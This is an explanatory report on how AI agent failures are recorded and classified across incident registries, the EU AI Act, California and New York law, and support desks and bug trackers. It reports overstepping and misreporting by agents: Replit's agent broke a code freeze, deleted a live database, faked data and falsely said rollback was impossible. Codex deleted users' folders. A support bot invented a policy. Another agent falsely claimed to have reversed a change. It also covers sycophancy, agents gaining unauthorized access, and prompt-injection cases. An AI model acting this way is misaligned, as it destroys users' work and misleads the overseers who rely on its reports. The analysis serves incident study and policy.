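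The case in which hidden text led an agent to buy an overpriced charger is both a safety incident and a security incident. A safety report might record that a shopping agent cost a customer money but omit the attack, which the customer never saw. The customer might not appear at all in a security report, which could describe only the hidden text and the flaw in the agent. The case of the wrong water filter involved no attacker, so much of a security form would not apply to it.

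Pustozerova and colleagues say the framework by Ezell and colleagues focuses on non-security incidents, which is surprising because the framework's main example is an attack. Their own list adds some useful details, especially changes to memory, the chain of delegation and messages between agents.

Collecting all this is risky because an attacker might cause an incident just to make a company reveal confidential information in its report. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that standardised reports avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough for each to contain many cases. This would protect privacy, but broad categories could hide a new kind of failure, much as Star's residual categories can.

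### The Agent Incident Registry

In September 2026, Kumar and colleagues completed a catalogue devoted to agents. They searched 17 kinds of sources, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and academic papers, and found 602 candidates. After merging 115 duplicates, they had 487 records of events disclosed since 2022. Each record includes a source link and a supporting quotation. They set aside another 52 leads because they couldn't retrieve any supporting source.

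The registry separates real harm, which somebody suffered, from demonstrations that harm was possible. A coding agent's deletion of a live database at the software company Replit counts as real harm. EchoLeak doesn't, because no source documented harm to a customer. The registry also classifies events by how they came to light.

| How the event came to light | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
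| Attack or attempted attack outside a test | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness disclosed so that the vendor could fix it | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

Of all the records, 38% involve real harm, but this is not the rate at which agents cause harm. Only five of the 285 disclosures and demonstrations involved real harm, since such work is usually meant to find a weakness before anybody gets hurt. By contrast, a failure without an attacker usually becomes public because it has already done damage. If researchers published another 100 harmless demonstrations, the share would fall to 31% even though agents were no safer.

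The same problem affects comparisons between agents. Among generative AI systems that acted themselves, 54% of the records for fully autonomous agents involve real harm, compared with 8% for assistants. But most of the assistant records are disclosures and demonstrations, while more than half of those for fully autonomous agents are attacks or failures. Among failures with no attacker, all four assistant records involve real harm, as do 13 of the 16 for fully autonomous agents. Autonomy may still increase the risk, but these records can't establish that it does.

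Calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how often people use agents without trouble. In a study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues found two matching incidents for 2024 and 12 for 2025 in the AI Incident Database. They also estimated that US users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that chatbots responded badly in 2.4 million and 4 million of them. The number of incidents rose sixfold, while the estimated share of bad responses fell from 60% to 33%. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures to all chatbots, but they show that incident counts and failure rates can move in opposite directions.

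The 92 failures with no attacker are probably the most relevant to the shoppers and businesses in the earlier examples. However, the registry includes self-directed physical machines as well as software, and its breakdown implies that 44 of the 92 involve such machines without generative AI. A generative AI system itself took the action in only 38, and 34 of these caused real harm. The other 10 failures include cases where a person acted on an AI system's output.

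Even this small group is useful for designing tests. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for agents, and found that every test involves an attacker's hidden instructions. An agent could therefore pass them all and still delete a database while cleaning up old files.

The labels are less certain than the precise numbers make them seem. One person assigned or settled the original labels, and a second checked all 487 records with those labels visible. This can catch mistakes, but a reviewer may accept a doubtful label that they wouldn't have chosen. Because two people didn't classify the records independently, the researchers don't report a measure of agreement. In 113 records, they marked it as debatable whether the agent itself had acted. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which could affect what they collected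 and how they labelled it.

Kumar and colleagues designed the registry to record how agents fail, but the public sources contain little of this information. The level of tool access is unknown for all 487 records, and for 390 it is unclear from the sources whether any safeguards worked. The trigger is listed as "other" in 113 records. Adding a permissions field to the older databases would therefore achieve little unless companies also released the information to fill it.

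### What language models can classify

Databases have thousands of incidents to classify, so they increasingly use language models. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the software behind the MIT tracker. In the original version, a model summarised the reports on each incident and chose the risk categories. It then rated the severity of the harm in a separate step that left out the reports' commentary, because the commentary had led to errors. The software also saved a short explanation of each decision so that people could check it.

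In spot checks, the software's severity rating was one or two points away from a human's for about 20% of incidents. The software did better on harms it could count than on those that depended on interpretation. MIT now reports that the software's output agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. MIT still advises users to treat trends in the data as indicative, partly because people choose which incidents to submit.

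Results elsewhere vary with the task. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) compared language models with a human on whether 100 incidents involved too much reliance on AI. The models and the human agreed on 78, with a kappa of 0.53, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) tested ChatGPT on a taxonomy of security incidents. ChatGPT's agreement with human coders was only about 0.55, significantly lower than the agreement among the humans. The researchers recommended using language models only to support human coders, though models have improved considerably since then.

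*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) tested a ranking of security risks against incident data and found much more disagreement. A reviewer labelled 1,200 incidents without seeing the models' answers and disagreed with their consensus 75% of the time. In the final decisions, the reviewer overruled the models on 553 incidents, or 46%. The drop may mean that the models were often right where the reviewer had first disagreed, or that their answers swayed the reviewer. The analysis attributes the disagreement to ambiguous categories, but it used only one reviewer, so it could not measure how often two humans would have agreed.

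Humans also seem to find causes harder to classify than harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, measured agreement between human coders on a sample of 150. Agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on how the system had failed. A language model that matches human coders may therefore still be unreliable about causes.

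Coders can agree on an incident's category without recording its cause. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the author and an independent engineer categorized 20 AI incidents and agreed on every one. Two of the incidents involved legal advice or citations that a model had invented. Both coders could have filed these under model hallucination, but they chose legal liability.

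## Which agent failures must be reported by law

Public incident databases depend on what companies and journalists choose to publish. A law can compel a company to report a failure, but its definition of an incident determines which failures the regulator learns about. That definition has no "other" category for failures that don't fit. A bank records a complaint about an agent under some code even if none fits well, but a company that decides its agent's failure isn't a reportable incident does not report it at all.

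### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to certain harms. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists them in a client alert: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The gym member who was hospitalized after an agent recommended deadlifts suffered serious harm to health, which counts even if the agent caused it only indirectly.

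Another reason the reporting duty doesn't cover most agents is that *Article 73* of the EU AI Act applies only to providers of high-risk systems on the EU market. The provider is the company that offers the system under its own name, which for an agent is usually the platform. A system is high-risk if it has one of the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring or credit scoring, or if the safety of certain regulated products, such as lifts, depends on it. Neither description fits a shopping agent or an agent that tidies up a gym's records.

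A provider of a high-risk system must report an incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused the harm, or is reasonably likely to have caused it. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. If a faulty update makes a hiring agent reject every applicant over 50, the provider must tell the regulator before altering the system to find the fault in any way that might affect later findings about the cause.

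Investigators also need logs. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, but does not explicitly require the logs to record tool calls, memory changes or delegation to other agents. Six months may be too short if an attacker corrupts an agent's memory gradually.

Article 73 is narrower where some older reporting systems already apply. For medical devices, for example, it requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. If a certified medical agent injured a patient, the report would go through the existing system for devices.

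### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, but did not change the wording of Article 73, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. However, the Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. These now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. Until then, a platform can reasonably argue that it has no legally high-risk system and so nothing to report. The Omnibus also postponed the logging requirement. The EU explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance much more expensive.

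Even after those dates, the Act will generally exempt high-risk systems that were already on the market unless their design changes significantly. Platforms update agents so often that few may stay exempt for long, although companies could dispute whether a new underlying model counts as a design change.

Companies have also waited a long time for guidance on what to report. The European Commission (2025) published a draft in September 2025, after the Act's deadline for the final version. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026, but Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft after the Omnibus.

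The Omnibus changed who receives some of the reports. A company that developed both the agent and its model will usually report to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. A start-up whose agent runs on another company's model will report to the regulator in the country where the incident happened. Incidents caused by one faulty model could therefore be reported to several authorities. National regulators must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident, so the Commission should be able to connect the reports.

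The Omnibus mentions agents by name in a list of codes for the organizations that check high-risk systems before sale. Code AIH 0401 is a residual category for "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". Most of today's agents arguably fall outside this category, because another code already covers systems based on general-purpose models.

### The duty on developers of general-purpose models

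Article 55 of the Act places a separate duty on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause harm across the EU market. The duty applies whether or not a system is high-risk. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, published by act legal, quotes the requirement to "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Commitment 9 of the EU's code of practice for these models sets out a procedure for meeting the duty, which binds developers whether or not they sign the code. The Commission has published a template for the reports and said that sending one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

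Of the laws discussed here, Article 55 comes closest to covering the gym member's injury. If the injury happened in the EU and a model with systemic risk wrote the advice, the model's developer would arguably have to report it. But the developer can only report an injury it knows about, and Article 55 does not require the gym software company to inform the developer.

### Critical safety incidents in California and New York

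California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a much higher threshold for reporting. It places the duty on frontier developers, meaning those that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (archive copy in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A platform that builds an agent on someone else's model has no duty to report. Members of the public may also submit reports.

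A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

- Someone gains access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without permission, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of the model causes death or bodily injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

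A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, by evading its developer's or user's control, or by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

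Property includes intangible property, so a deleted database could in principle count. But the faulty update in the insurance example, which deleted the databases of 40 gyms, cost $1.2 million in total, about one eight-hundredth of the threshold. An accidental deletion also isn't obviously a cyberattack or a crime.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version, in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines these terms almost word for word as California does. Its deadlines are stricter than California's, as the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out. The New York deadlines in the table come from New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026).

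| Law | Deadline | Recipient | What the public and other developers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days, 10 for a death, or 2 for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread breach of EU law | National regulator or the AI Office | Article 73 does not provide for publication |
| AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The reporting duty does not include publication |
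| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police in urgent cases | Anonymized yearly summary from 2027 |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services, or an authority such as the police in urgent cases | Anonymized yearly summary from 2028 |

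Both states exempt the reports from public records requests. The yearly summaries go to the governor and legislators, and must leave out anything that would reveal trade secrets or weaken a developer's security. Because so few incidents are reportable, it may be hard to describe one usefully without identifying the company, so a competitor whose model has the same defect might not learn much from the summaries.

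The state laws also require little information about causes. A report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The two offices could ask for more, but the laws don't require them to ask why the model acted as it did.

### Four failures under each law

The table assumes that the EU's high-risk rules already apply and that the model is powerful enough to fall under Article 55 and both state laws.

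| Failure | Article 73 | Article 55 | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shopping agent buys the wrong water filter | No, because the agent isn't high-risk | No, because the harm is too small | No |
| An agent deletes a gym's customer database | No, because the agent isn't high-risk | Only if the loss is serious harm to property or breaches fundamental rights | No, because the loss is far below $1 billion |
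| An agent's advice puts a gym member in hospital | No, unless the agent is high-risk | Arguably yes, if the developer learns of it | Probably not, because there was no loss of control |
| An agent enters another company's systems during its developer's own tests | No, if the system isn't on the market yet | Possibly, if this causes one of the harms in the Act | Only if it deceived its developer and showed a greater catastrophic risk, or caused injury or catastrophic harm |

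The wrong filter falls below every threshold, and would even if the same fault cost 500 shoppers $40 each, or $20,000 in total. None of these laws requires a report merely because many small failures have a common cause.

The deleted database would probably also go unreported under all of them. A gym in the EU might still have to notify its data protection regulator, because losing members' records can count as a personal data breach. The regulator would then record the incident as a data breach, whether or not the gym mentioned the agent.

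For injuries, reporting under the state laws depends heavily on the phrase "loss of control", which neither law defines. The member with the slipped disc followed bad advice from an agent that was doing its job. The agent that burned someone by setting a sauna heater too high is a harder case. A lawyer could argue that nobody was in control of the heater, and this part of the definition requires only one injury. The developer would probably reply that the agent made an ordinary mistake while carrying out its task.

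Pustozerova and colleagues note that agents in incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 exceeded their intended limits and gained unauthorized access to outside systems. Whether California requires the developer to report such an event depends largely on how the agent behaved towards the developer. If the agent openly attacked the wrong target and did no catastrophic damage, the developer would probably have no duty to report. If it disguised its actions to get past the developer's monitoring, the duty might apply, unless the test was meant to provoke that kind of deception. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and the intrusion might appear in one of these.

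Deception of this kind is the only trigger in any of the four laws that doesn't require actual harm, so a weakness like EchoLeak, with no documented harm, would not normally have to be reported.

### Why the thresholds are high

California's legislature explained its choice in the law itself, saying it wanted to alert policymakers and the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also had a political reason for restraint, since Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. A California Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch".

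High thresholds also have a practical advantage, because a regulator could not investigate every wrong purchase. If one in 10,000 of Visa's 106 million disputes in 2025 had involved an agent's mistake, a law covering all such mistakes would have produced 10,600 reports that year. That is about seven times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database has collected in total. Most of the reports would have contained little more than the fact that somebody received the wrong item.

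When companies must report only severe incidents, a defect may cause many small losses before it causes one the regulator hears about. Trout and colleagues would keep mandatory disclosure for severe incidents and add a voluntary, anonymized database at NIST, the US standards agency, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. The database could capture some smaller failures if companies had a reason to contribute.

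The states may also revise their definitions. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but it doesn't have to review the definition of a critical safety incident. New York's office can recommend changes to any part of the state's law, but its first report isn't due until 2028. For now, the platform's support desk is more likely than any AI regulator to have a record of a shopper who got the wrong filter.

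## How support desks and bug trackers sort agent failures

A platform's support desk can receive complaints about failures too small for any of these laws. Most companies keep their support tickets private, but several makers of coding agents take bug reports on public forums or on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and track problems. Usually the user picks a topic from a menu and fills in a form. Software or a staff member then does a first check, called triage. Someone judges how severe the problem is, assigns it to a team and eventually closes it, often with a label such as "duplicate".

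### Menus and forms

Replit's agent builds apps from plain-language instructions, and the company's help centre topics include "Billing and refunds", "Agent and AI" and "Database". If the agent deleted a gym's customer records, all three could apply. The help centre aims to resolve most problems without staff. For unwanted changes, Replit explains how to return to a checkpoint, a saved earlier version of the project. That is probably the quickest remedy, but users who recover their work have little reason to report what the agent did.

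Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, takes bug reports on a public forum and billing questions by email. One user posted *Cursor may occasionally delete files without permission* on the forum, filling in fields for the software version, operating system, AI model and steps to reproduce the bug. The model field is useful because Cursor offers models from several developers. The user wrote "It happens occasionally" under steps to reproduce. The post had no field for what the user had told the agent to do.

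Cursor's *How we handle Bug Reports* explains that staff prioritize bugs by how many users they affect, how badly they disrupt work and how complex the repair is. Bugs that engineers can reproduce are the most likely to be fixed quickly. This is sensible for ordinary software, which tends to fail the same way under the same conditions, but it can put reports of agent failures at a disadvantage. A language model can respond differently to the same instruction, so an agent might delete a folder once and behave well in the next twenty attempts.

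Users often can't supply better evidence. In *Cursor delete files*, a user had lost files on several kinds of machine but had no logs and no reliable way to repeat the problem. In *Cursor/Claude Code deleted my entire Documents folder on macOS*, another user couldn't tell whether to blame Cursor, Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) or macOS.

Zed, a competing editor, has a separate form, *Bug Report (AI)*, for failures of its agent. The form has fields for the expected behaviour, the actual behaviour and the model's provider, and it automatically labels each report "ai". Staff can therefore find these reports and check whether a complaint is specific to one provider's models.

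### Triage by software

Popular agents attract more reports than their makers can easily read. AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, describes an analysis of about 26,000 closed issues on Claude Code's public tracker. Bots had marked about 9,990 as duplicates, and another 3,092 were closed as stale, or inactive. According to a change note in a copy of Anthropic's code repository, the script that closed stale issues ignored comments posted after the stale warning, so it closed some issues even though users had replied.

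Vercel, which maintains the web development framework Next.js, also tried closing inactive issues, but found that timestamps didn't show whether an issue was a duplicate, expected behaviour or a real bug that nobody had revisited. It then built an agent to research the backlog, and maintainers used the results to decide what to close. Open issues fell from 2,244 to 995 in less than four weeks. AI can also add to the work. A developer complained in *build*, a change to the bug report template for the app toolkit Electron, that reports filed by AI agents had been "horrible to triage" because they were too long and focused on the wrong information.

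An AI support agent can also dismiss a complaint by making up a reason. In April 2025, Cursor logged some users out when they switched computers. A support bot that signed its emails "Sam" told one of them that this was expected because a subscription covered only one device. Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell then said publicly that no such policy existed and that the company was investigating whether a recent security change had caused the problem. Until then, anyone who believed the bot would have thought the logouts were intentional.

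### What the closing label changes

Companies publish little about how they route tickets, so the last column of this table is partly inferred from their public replies and policies.

| Label | What staff usually do | Does it reach people who can change the model? |
|---|---|---|
| User error | Explain the correct setting or procedure | Rarely |
| Billing | Check whether the charge was correct | Rarely |
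| Working as intended | Close the ticket or suggest a feature request | Only if someone questions the design |
| Duplicate | Link the ticket to an earlier one | Only if the earlier one does |
| Model behaviour | Adjust the agent's instructions or safeguards, or contact the model developer | Most likely, but they may work for another company |

Replit does not refund charges for using its agent because, it says, the computing work has already been done. In the forum post *Where is the refund policy for bugs the agent creates*, a customer describes three days of a blank white screen and asks for compensation for the cost of fixing a bug the agent created. The customer complains of "getting stonewalled" and being sent to the billing page. Replit's policy is understandable, since it has to pay for computing whether or not the result is any good. Under that policy, though, billing staff only need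 to know whether the agent ran, not why it broke the app.

Marking reports as duplicates helps when they share a cause, because it shows how many people a bug affects. With agents, the same symptom can easily have different causes. One user may lose files because the editor saved them incorrectly, and another because the model chose the wrong folder. If a bot merges the two reports, engineers may fix the editor and close both.

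Several labels can also be correct at once. In July 2026, some users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex reported that the GPT-5.6 model had unexpectedly deleted files. Thibault Sottiaux, who works on Codex at OpenAI, explained that this happened most often when the user had given Codex full access without a sandbox, an isolated area that limits damage (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model tried to point `$HOME`, the setting that locates the user's personal folder, to a temporary folder, but made what Sottiaux called "an honest mistake" and deleted the real folder instead. Support staff could call this user error because the user had granted full access, working as intended because full access permits deletion, or model behaviour because nobody asked the model to delete the folder. Their choice could determine whether OpenAI rewrites a warning, requires a sandbox or retrains the model.

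### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's agent. *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025), a Register article stored in the AI Incident Database, reports that he was delighted at first, even after running up $607.70 in extra charges in three and a half days. On 18 July, he complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. The agent then deleted the app's live production database.

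SaaStr reported losing 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, during which the agent was supposed to change nothing, and SaaStr says the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent then said that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway, and on 19 July he reported that it had worked. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit had already documented that rollbacks included database changes. The next day Lemkin tried to impose another freeze, and the agent broke it within seconds.

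The recovery made the loss less severe, but not every record mentions the recovery. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), refers to "permanent data loss". Tom's Hardware reported that the agent, when Lemkin asked, scored the catastrophe 95 out of 100. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) uses a five-point scale on which immediate, irreversible harm scores 5 and severe harm that takes extensive manual work to repair scores 4. On that scale, a support worker might reasonably have given the ticket a 5 on 18 July and a 4 a day later.

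The agent's explanation was that it had "panicked instead of thinking" when it saw empty query results, and SaaStr repeats this with "panicked" in quotation marks. The explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model asked why it did something produces a plausible answer that may be wrong, just as the claim that rollback was impossible was wrong.

On 20 July, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database". He called this unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. NDTV reported that he also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem to determine what had happened. The company's account places the fault in the agent's access to live data but does not explain why the model issued the command.

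The table matches possible support labels to the problems in SaaStr's account and to Replit's response.

| Label | What it fits | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Product flaw | The agent could reach live data while it was building the app | Separate development and production databases |
| Model behaviour | The agent ignored the freeze and made false statements | No change to the model among the repairs SaaStr lists |
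| Documentation | The agent could not look up how rollback worked | Access to Replit's internal documentation |
| Feature request | Lemkin could not discuss plans without risking changes to the app | A planning-only mode |
| User error | Lemkin let an agent work on an app with real data | None needed once the databases were separate |
| Billing | Lemkin had paid for the agent's work | A refund |

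Separating the development and production databases was probably the most valuable repair because it protects live data whatever causes the model to delete things, and Replit could do it without first explaining the model's behaviour. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a report by the German technology site heise online, the separation was soon in beta testing and due to reach all users within weeks. In Replit's 2026 documentation, the editor works with the development database and the published app uses the production one.

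The code freeze was harder to fix. Fortune (2025) quotes Masad as saying that Replit had heard the "pain loud and clear", and the company offered the planning mode. SaaStr welcomed it but doubted that it would enforce a freeze, since the agent could still make changes outside that mode. Replit also now leaves the database unchanged by default during a rollback and restores production data through a separate procedure. An agent would therefore be right to tell a user today that an ordinary rollback would not restore the live database.

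Lemkin received a public apology and a refund within days, unlike the customer with the white screen. This may be partly because his loss was more severe, but a well-known customer who posts each day's events online is also more likely to reach the chief executive.

### When "user error" is fair

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure in an automated system over which they had limited control. The person protects the technology's reputation by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In one of Elish's cases, the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, a light on the control panel showed that a valve had received the signal to close, but not whether it had closed. The operators misread the situation and received much of the blame.

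In its account of the deletion, SaaStr asks "Our fault?" and explains that the team never imagined that the preview and development versions would share one database. Lemkin had also repeatedly told the agent to stop making changes. A support worker who closed this ticket as user error would have blamed Lemkin for a deletion he had tried to prevent, and Replit might have kept the shared database.

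The label is more defensible in a Google developer forum thread titled *Formal Complaint Regarding Deletion of a Critical Project File*. Another user asked the complainant, "why did you approve the model to delete a file?" and said that users have to approve every change by default. If the screen clearly showed the deletion and the complainant clicked "approve", they made a mistake. But a person who has approved two hundred harmless commands may not read the next one carefully, and a company that relies on such approvals should expect this. The accusation came from a fellow user, so people can end up in a crumple zone even when the company doesn't put them there.

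The Codex deletions fall in between. A user who turned off the sandbox accepted some risk, but could hardly have predicted that the model would delete their personal folder instead of a temporary one. A reasonable test is whether the user could have foreseen and prevented the failure with the information and controls they had. Even if they could have, the product may need a better warning.

Companies can also assign the loss to users regardless of who made the mistake. In *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*, Schneider (2025) reports that Cursor's terms made users bear all the risks of using AI suggestions. Those terms determine who pays, and support staff shouldn't treat them as a finding about the cause.

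### Security reports and failures with no attacker

Security flaws usually go through a separate channel. Cursor sends ordinary bugs to its public forum but tells people to report vulnerabilities to a dedicated email address, so that attackers don't learn about them before they're fixed.

A vulnerability that a company has confirmed often receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, which refers to an entry in a public list of security flaws. If version 2.3 of a coding agent runs commands hidden in a project file and version 2.4 blocks them, the entry lists the product and the affected versions, so customers can search their computers for version 2.3 and update them. The system works less well for a model's tendency to delete the wrong folder. Retraining might reduce the rate from one task in 1,000 to one in 5,000, so no version would be clearly safe. The tendency also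 isn't usually considered a vulnerability unless an attacker can exploit it.

A flaw can receive a CVE even if customers have no patch to install. EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot, received the identifier CVE-2025-32711 even though Microsoft fixed it on its own servers. It involved an attacker, an identifiable product and a definite repair.

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, make a similar distinction. Google's bounty programme for its AI products, which opened in October 2025, pays for reports of "rogue actions", in which an attacker makes an AI product change a victim's account or data. It excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety rules) and alignment problems, and asks people to report these with the feedback tools inside the product. Google argues that fixing such problems takes long-term work and data from many users, so paying for individual reports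 doesn't suit them. OpenAI's safety bounty, which opened in March 2026, covers attacks that use text to hijack an agent, but only if they succeed at least half the time.

These are reasonable rules for deciding whom to pay. A company could not afford to reward every report of an odd answer, and an attack that works reliably is more dangerous than one that rarely works. But an agent that deletes the wrong folder once in 1,000 tasks would delete 1,000 wrong folders a day if people gave it a million tasks a day. Because no attacker was involved, a report of the failure would go to the ordinary support queue, where staff would have trouble reproducing the problem.

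Such failures appear to be a growing share of known incidents. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents involving agents. Those with no attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in January to October 2026, while those with an attacker rose from 50 to 59. The catalogue includes 28 incidents from companies' own evaluations, so some of the growth may reflect more testing or openness about it. It classes 25 incidents as "wrong target", meaning that an agent acted on the wrong environment, path, recipient or amount. The overpaid supplier invoice would fit there. Another 27 come under "unchecked authority", where a human process would have required a confirmation or a limit.

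In the registry by Kumar and colleagues, by contrast, disclosed vulnerabilities far outnumber failures that involved no attacker. The registry draws heavily on security researchers, who have established channels for publishing their findings and are sometimes paid for them.

### Category counts from bug trackers

Researchers have begun to count what users report about agents. The table shows some of their main categories.

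| Study | Material | Counts |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3,864 bugs in three coding tools | 826 API and integration errors, 613 configuration problems, 385 problems with AI behaviour |
| Shah and colleagues | 385 faults in open-source agent projects | 155 in infrastructure and reliability, 86 in reasoning and control |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | 547 safety failures in coding agents | 411 degraded a system, 170 lost data, 101 breached security |

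In *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026), Zhang, Uddin and colleagues studied closed bug reports for Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. AI behaviour caused only 10% of the bugs, and 145 reports (3.8%) concerned a model that failed to follow explicit instructions. Most problems arose in the software around the model, for example when an API (an interface through which programs exchange data) rejected a request.

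The share for AI behaviour is low partly because of how the researchers defined a bug. They argue that a model's wrong output or misreading of an instruction isn't a bug unless it happens consistently, and add that users rarely report such behaviour. They also removed duplicates, obsolete reports, tests and reports caused by user misuse or configuration errors, which left 3,864 of 6,051 closed bugs. Shah and colleagues likewise filtered out user mistakes and problems that nobody could reproduce. These choices are normal in software research, but they remove many of the cases in which an agent misbehaved once or support staff blamed the user. Neither study can therefore show how often "user error" was the wrong label.

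*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examines 20,574 coding sessions, so it does not depend on anyone filing a report. Failure to follow instructions caused 36.5% of the problems it identified, more than any other cause. That share isn't directly comparable with the 3.8% of bugs, because the researchers looked specifically for conflicts between developers and their agents. Still, it supports the suspicion that users put up with many ignored instructions without opening a ticket. In another 26.9% of cases, the conversation showed the failure but not its source.

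Al Hasan and Biswas searched GitHub issues for safety failures that occurred during ordinary use. They used language models to narrow 16,586 issues to 789, and human annotators confirmed 547. Of these, 326, or about 60%, were rated high or critical severity. The researchers had already removed functional bugs without operational impact, so this share doesn't mean that most agent failures are severe.

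One of their cases also shows why a complaint may reach the wrong support desk, and reach it late. A developer asked Claude Code to set up a small database on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The agent chose an enterprise-grade product at $375 a month and duplicated other services without warning. Six months later the developer received a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30. Microsoft's support staff would probably see a billing complaint about services that somebody had ordered, while Claude Code's tracker would treat the same loss as a failure of the agent.

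### When users approve of the problem

Many AI products also collect feedback through two buttons, which sort responses into only two categories. *Wink* (2026), a study of a coding agent in an editor with "Like" and "Dislike" buttons, describes several kinds of misbehaviour that could lead to a dislike. The agent may have ignored an instruction, changed something nobody mentioned or got stuck in a loop. Engineers have to read the session to find out which. A bigger problem arises when users like an answer that is bad for them.

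OpenAI's update of 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, caused this problem on a large scale. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to the company's review, published a week after the release, the update had done well in automated tests and users in a small trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy, and it went ahead because of the favourable results. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April, after users had posted examples of the flattery online.

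The ratings may have contributed to the fault as well as hiding it. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT as a training signal. OpenAI thought this might have weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy, since people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Ezell and colleagues note that the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

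A support desk would have been unlikely to catch this sycophancy. Someone whose bad business plan ChatGPT has just praised has no complaint, and if they rate the response at all, they probably give it a thumbs-up. OpenAI responded by promising to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the ratings and trial results look good.

Agents can earn undeserved approval in the same way. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a coding agent that falsely claimed to have reversed an unauthorized change and reported that no differences remained. The developer checked and filed a bug report. A developer who believed the agent might have pressed "Like", and the company would then have counted the failure as a success.

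## How much a category reveals about the cause

A platform's staff may hope to learn why their agent fails from total counts of ratings, support labels and reason codes. This works only if each cause tends to produce its own pattern of labels. Statisticians have a model for inferring causes from labels, and one of its main uses is studying causes of death.

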